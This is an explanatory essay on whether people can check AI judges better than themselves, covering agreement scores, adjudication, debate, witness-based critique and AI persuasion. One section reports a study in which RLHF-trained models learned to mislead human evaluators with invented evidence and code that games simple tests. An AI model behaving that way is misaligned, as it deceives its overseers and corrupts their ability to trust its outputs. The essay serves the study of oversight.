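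But knowing how a person reached a verdict can also be a reason to trust it less. Braham also described marking 49 answers to an ethics exam question and then having Claude mark them with a grading scheme. Braham thought Claude did better. Braham had missed things, tired of the handwriting, gone easier on neat scripts, and been lenient or harsh in runs. This was one teacher's informal test.

Schwitzgebel also distinguishes writing a text from approving one that a model has written. It is easy to accept a phrase already on the page that one would never have chosen. The same could happen with marks. If the editor gives the streetlight essay a 4 before seeing that the model did too, their agreement is some evidence that the model is right. Her approval is much weaker evidence if she sees the model's 4 first, because she might have approved a 9 just as readily.

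## Can people check a judgement that may be better than their own?

An agreement score counts every disagreement with the editor as the model's mistake. This does little harm while the model is much worse than she is, because most of the disagreements are its mistakes, but it does a lot of harm once the model is better than she is.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that ranking models by how often they agree with a less accurate judge can reverse their true order. Suppose an editor sorts 100 essays into good and bad and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A agrees with the editor on the 80 and on the 15 essays they both get wrong, so its agreement score is 95%. Model B shares only 5 of the editor's mistakes, so it scores 85% even though it is more accurate than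 Model A.

The proof assumes that the better models never get a question wrong when the weaker judge gets it right, which is only roughly true of real models. Dorner and colleagues also tried a realistic case, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to grade ten leading models on a large multiple-choice test. Llama was right on 79% of the questions. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

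### Asking third parties

If an editor and a model disagree about an essay, other people can decide who was right. They shouldn't know which verdict is the model's, since some of them will trust editors or distrust AI. It is safer still to show them neither verdict and have them judge the essay themselves.

Suppose the editor and the model each sort 1,000 essays into those worth publishing and those not, and they disagree about 150. The adjudicators side with the model on 90 of these and with the editor on 60. The editor and the model agree on the other 850, so they are right or wrong together on those. The model is therefore right about 30 more essays than the editor, a lead of 3 percentage points. If every dispute were decided by a coin toss, a split this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

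But adjudicators make mistakes too. Say they get 20% of the disputes wrong, whoever was right. If the model was really right about $M$ of the 150, the number of disputes they award to it is

$$0.8M + 0.2(150 - M) = 90,$$

which gives $M = 100$. The true split is about 100 to 50, and the model's lead is 5 points. Random mistakes pull the split towards even, so they hide part of the lead of whoever is better.

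That correction only works if the adjudicators' mistakes are independent of the editor's. Suppose 40 of the 100 disputes that the model got right concern essays like the streetlight one, and the adjudicators, like the editor, love fine prose and skip tables. They side with the editor on all 40 and still get 20% of the other 110 wrong.

| Adjudicators | Side with the model | Side with the editor | Apparent lead |
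|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 100 | 50 | Model, by 5 points |
| Get 20% wrong at random | 90 | 60 | Model, by 3 points |
| Also share the editor's bias | 58 | 92 | Editor, by 3.4 points |

A developer who applied the same correction to the last row would conclude that the editor was ahead by 5.7 points, so the correction makes the error worse.

Checking whether the adjudicators agree with each other doesn't help either. Two adjudicators who each err at random 20% of the time will agree on 68% of the disputes. Two who share the editor's bias will agree on about 77%, because they always agree about the 40 elegant essays. From that figure, the developer would estimate that each errs on about 14% of the disputes, when each actually errs on 41%.

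The developer can catch this by mixing in essays with planted flaws, some of them beautifully written, and checking which flaws the adjudicators miss. The adjudicators should also get a sample of the 850 undisputed essays. Otherwise nobody will find the mistakes that the editor and the model share, and the adjudicators will know that every essay they see is in dispute.

### What people found when they looked again

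Evaluators can sometimes improve their ratings just by rechecking them. Before the discussions in the 52-critique test of the LMCA dataset, Emery Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings while able to see those of the best judge models. Her average distance from the group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper and colleagues report that seeing the models' ratings seemed to help very little compared with double-checking.

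So much of the gap between Cooper and the group's considered view may have come from slips that she could find by herself. Nobody tested this by having her re-check some critiques without the models' ratings. Part of the drop also arises because the group's average includes her own final ratings.

Selective re-checking can bias a benchmark. An evaluator who re-checks only the items where she and one model disagree will fix her errors that counted against that model but leave the errors they both made. This alone will raise the model's agreement score.

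It is easier to settle who was right in mathematics. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, cleaned up a set of Olympiad-level problems and had two judge models mark GPT-5's answers against the reference answers. The judges were GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, an older model made for this benchmark. The judges disagreed about 338 answers, and two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these. In the reviewed cases where the benchmark itself was not at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time.

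Most of its mistakes were simple ones, such as failing to see that two fractions were equal. In a harder dispute, the mathematicians used a panel of language models to help show that two formulas always give the same result. The panel included GPT-5, whose answers they were checking. Using a model to help check its own answers matters little when people can read the resulting proof, but it would matter a lot for an essay, which has no proof to read.

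The benchmark was at fault in 14 of the 100 cases. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$ such that $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The reference answer lists four pairs, none with a number above 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$ and $81 + 4 = 85 = 5 \times 17$. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that covers such pairs, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been told to treat the reference answer as correct. Omni-Judge marked it right, though for the wrong reasons. When a judge model follows such instructions, its verdicts reflect the answer key, including any mistakes in it.

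The same study shows why cases where the judges agree need checking. For 28 problems that were missing their diagrams, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 as wrong. Someone who looked only at the judges' disagreements would have found at most one of these errors.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra on 990 items from three benchmarks. A person who couldn't see the benchmarks' answers re-judged every item that either judge had apparently got wrong, plus a sample that both had apparently got right. On two of the tasks, GPT-6's lead was 1.7 and 3.3 points larger under the human verdicts than under the benchmarks' answers, so the agreement scores had understated it.

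The rule for settling disagreements can undo the benefit of bringing in people. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two of the researchers re-judged cases where language models' verdicts conflicted with a dataset's labels. They worked separately, then discussed the cases on which they differed. If they still disagreed, they took a majority vote among five verdicts: their own two, the original label and those of the two models under test. When both models had rejected the original label, the models would win every such vote by three to two, so their own votes would decide whether they were right.

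An adjudicator may also need to say that neither side could have been right. The physicists in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) checked whether each problem was well posed and its reference solution correct before deciding whether the model or the automatic grader had made the mistake. After their re-grading, several leading physics benchmarks turned out to be nearly saturated. Some disputes about essays probably have no right answer either, because the rubric doesn't say how much a buried flaw should lower the grade.

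### How much of the checking can a model do?

Adjudication is slow. At ten minutes an essay, 150 disputes would take three adjudicators a total of 75 hours. A developer might therefore let a judge model do most of the adjudication and have people correct for its bias.

Say a judge model approves 80% of 10,000 answers from a new AI system. People check 200 of these answers and approve 70%, while the judge approved 80% of the same 200. The developer subtracts the 10-point difference and estimates that 70% of all 10,000 answers are good. This removes the judge's bias, but the estimate still depends heavily on which 200 answers people happened to check.

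The number of human labels (verdicts that people supply) this saves depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible weighting, the same precision requires only a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the human labels otherwise needed. A correlation of 0.6 cuts 1,000 labels to 640. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging and verdicts are either right or wrong, so people must still supply at least 500 of the 1,000 labels. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

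The theorem assumes the human labels are correct, so it is about how much labour a judge model can save. If the people checking the 200 answers share the editor's taste, the correction moves the estimate towards her taste.

### Giving people less to check

People may be able to check a better judge if they don't have to judge the whole work themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces an early version to Irving and colleagues, who in 2018 had debaters point out information to a judge with limited ability to classify an image. In a debate about the streetlight essay, the side arguing for a 4 would point to the table, and the other side would have to explain why the table doesn't justify that score. The debate would lead the editor to read the table, though she would still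 have to weigh the two arguments.

The evidence is encouraging for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker language models in the same role didn't improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a benefit for weak judges, perhaps because it instead tested whether a critic helps the judge check one particular answer.

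Debaters often have to defend assigned positions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes an alternative in which two expert models that already disagree look for the truth together while a weaker judge consults them. This should lead to fewer bad arguments made just to win. But if both models miss the same error, they can agree on a wrong answer without the judge hearing an objection.

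Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which is so long or tangled that nobody can find the mistake in it. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included a clarity score in the LMCA rubric.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the person's job further, to judging one claim at a time. The method relies on a "witness", something that proves an answer wrong and that a person can check by reading only a small part of the answer. In the Olympiad problem, the pair 9 and 2 is a witness against the reference answer, and even someone who couldn't have solved the problem can check it in a few seconds.

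In their procedure, one model writes a mathematics question and its own answer, and the other models look for faults in both. If the question survives, the others answer it and the model that wrote it looks for errors in their answers. A critic can say that an answer contains a particular error, that the question is ill-posed, or that the answer leaves out steps a checker would need. The last complaint guards against obfuscated arguments, because an answer that nobody can follow loses. A panel of models rules on each complaint, and people step in when the panel isn't unanimous. An answer counts as correct if no complaint against it succeeds.

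Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, 352 questions and about 90 hours of human work. They then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.98 or more with those based on human verdicts, even when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator. GPT-3.5 was by far the weakest at answering the questions, so ruling on a specific complaint must be much easier than solving the problem. This is some of the best evidence that a weaker judge can check a stronger one, though the weaker judge still needs a critic that can find the error.

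An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. About 4% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Most of the contradictions involved weak models, whose errors the critics had missed. If two strong models made the same mistake, their answers wouldn't contradict each other, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

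Marro and colleagues warn against stretching the method to fields where errors have no witnesses. It seems to apply partly to essays. The editor can check in a minute whether "the next town had the same 25% drop without the lights", but she can't check "the essay is shallow" in the same way. The method is also better at lowering marks than raising them. If the model gives a 9 to an odd, original essay that the editor gave a 4, it can rebut her objections one at a time, but no single sentence will prove that the essay is brilliant.

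### Corrected or only persuaded

In all these methods, one or more models generate arguments that a person's judgement is wrong. If the editor then changes her 9 to a 4, she may have seen the problem with the table, or the model may just be better at arguing than she is. An observer who doesn't know what score the essay deserves can't tell which happened.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with models that are now old and small. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with rewards that imitated people's approval, to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. After training, the models' answers were barely more correct, but people approved them more often.

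| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about this kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators chose between two answers to each question, and their error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. This result came from using a reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on the same kind of task, much as the magazine's model learned from the editor's marks.

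Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but after training they defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. Their programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that a hurried checker would write. A probe that was nearly perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models. The evaluators had to check answers against passages thousands of words long, so more time would surely have helped them.

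Current models are far more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

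A change of opinion on a policy isn't a mistake, and some of these people may have learned something. People's views moved more when a persuader made more checkable claims, but it is worrying that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The proportion of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones.

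The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, though it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. This suggests that a simple precaution in adjudication would be to have the model make one short claim at a time and give people time to check each one.

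### Wrong verdicts as controls

A developer can measure how much of the model's influence on the editor comes from correcting her mistakes by also having it argue for wrong verdicts. This requires essays whose right verdict is known, such as sound essays with planted flaws and repaired versions of flawed ones. The model argues for the right verdict on half of the essays and makes an equally long and careful case for the wrong verdict on the other half. The editor gives her own verdict first, then reads a case against it without knowing whether the model is arguing for the right verdict.

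Suppose she changes her mind about 60 of 100 essays when the model's argument supports the right verdict, and about 55 of 100 when it supports the wrong one. Under the rule for weighing a second opinion, her change of mind multiplies the odds that the model is right by 60/55, or 1.09. If the odds started even, the chance rises from 50% to only 52%, so her change of mind is very weak evidence, even if it is sincere. If arguments for the wrong verdict had changed her mind only 10 times in 100, her change of mind would multiply the odds by 6 and raise the chance to 86%.

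The controls need to be as persuasive as the real cases. A model may argue less persuasively for a verdict it has reason to think wrong, and its safety training may make it less likely to mislead anyone. The editor would then look better at resisting bad arguments than she is. It would help to match the cases in length and number of checkable claims, and to train a different model with a reward for each wrong verdict it persuades her to accept. The planted flaws may also be easier to judge than the disputes that matter, so the figure of 10 in 100 might not hold for a subtle question about ethics.

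The editor's later work can also show whether she understood the problem with the streetlight essay. If she did, she should look for a comparison town in the next essay about crime, without the model's help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* included a similar test, in which people's accuracy on related subtopics went from 50.6% to 58.4%. Chance could easily explain that difference, so it isn't clear that they had learned anything they could use again.

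The developer could also ask for her verdict again after a few months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If she goes back to a 9, her change of verdict was probably never a firm correction, but this is weak evidence, because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

### Recognising better philosophy

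Conceptual questions are the hardest case, because few essays have a known right verdict and can serve as controls. Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI philosophy to the hands that image generators used to draw with six fingers or two thumbs. Anybody could see those mistakes, so developers got quick feedback, and they could collect more good pictures of hands. Philosophy also has little good training data and plenty of bad data, but people can't easily tell how well an AI is doing at it or collect more good examples.

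The image generators did get much better at hands, as Dai later noted. One commenter suspected that their landscapes had been just as bad as the hands all along, but that people weren't as good at noticing what was wrong with them. If so, developers fix only the errors that people notice. A judge model could improve in the same uneven way if developers correct it whenever its philosophy looks bad.

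Another commenter expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and to refuse to give it power. The commenter saw philosophy that only looks good as one example of models telling people what they would approve of, and thought researchers should work on that general problem. Dai replied that developers will optimise AI systems for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Dai also thought a society could probably recover from a bad economic policy that had looked good, but might use new technology to lock in its mistaken values for ever.

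The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes a more hopeful view in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The post puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they didn't, it argues, they would probably come closer than people do. People already seem to know things they can't verify, for example that stars go on existing after they have receded out of sight. Evolution selected for a general ability to reason, not for this knowledge, and developers could aim at good philosophy much more directly.

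The post's "escalating ladder" is a plan for checking judgement better than one's own. It relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers, for example, can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write like him. Human philosophers would grade AI systems until the best systems were somewhat better at philosophy than they were, and those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would mark the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they liked the conclusion, which partly avoids McGrath's worry that people give the top score to whichever moral expert agrees with them.

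If each generation on the ladder had a 90% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that they survived ten generations would be only 35%. A bias that every grader shares would survive much more easily, because no grader would mark it down. Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking whether several separately trained systems reach the same answers. Agreement would be good evidence only if the systems' errors were unrelated, but they would all have learned from the same philosophers' marks.

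The post also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that doesn't need anyone to grade philosophy. Developers would build systems that reason differently, with one giving more weight to intuition and another to simplicity. They would find out which system does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, then ask it about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for uncheckable ones, and that in ethics even flawless reasoning may reach wrong conclusions if it starts from the wrong intuitions.

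Dai and Bentham's Bulldog disagree mainly about whether people can recognise philosophy better than their own. The adjudication experiments in mathematics support Bentham's Bulldog on specific mistakes, since even GPT-3.5 could rule on those. A philosopher doesn't have to trust an AI much if it shows them an invalid step, as it could with the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia. The persuasion experiments support Dai on judging a long and fluent case as a whole. The ladder therefore seems more reliable for weeding out bad arguments than for choosing between the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian, who Bentham's Bulldog concedes might be equally good philosophers.
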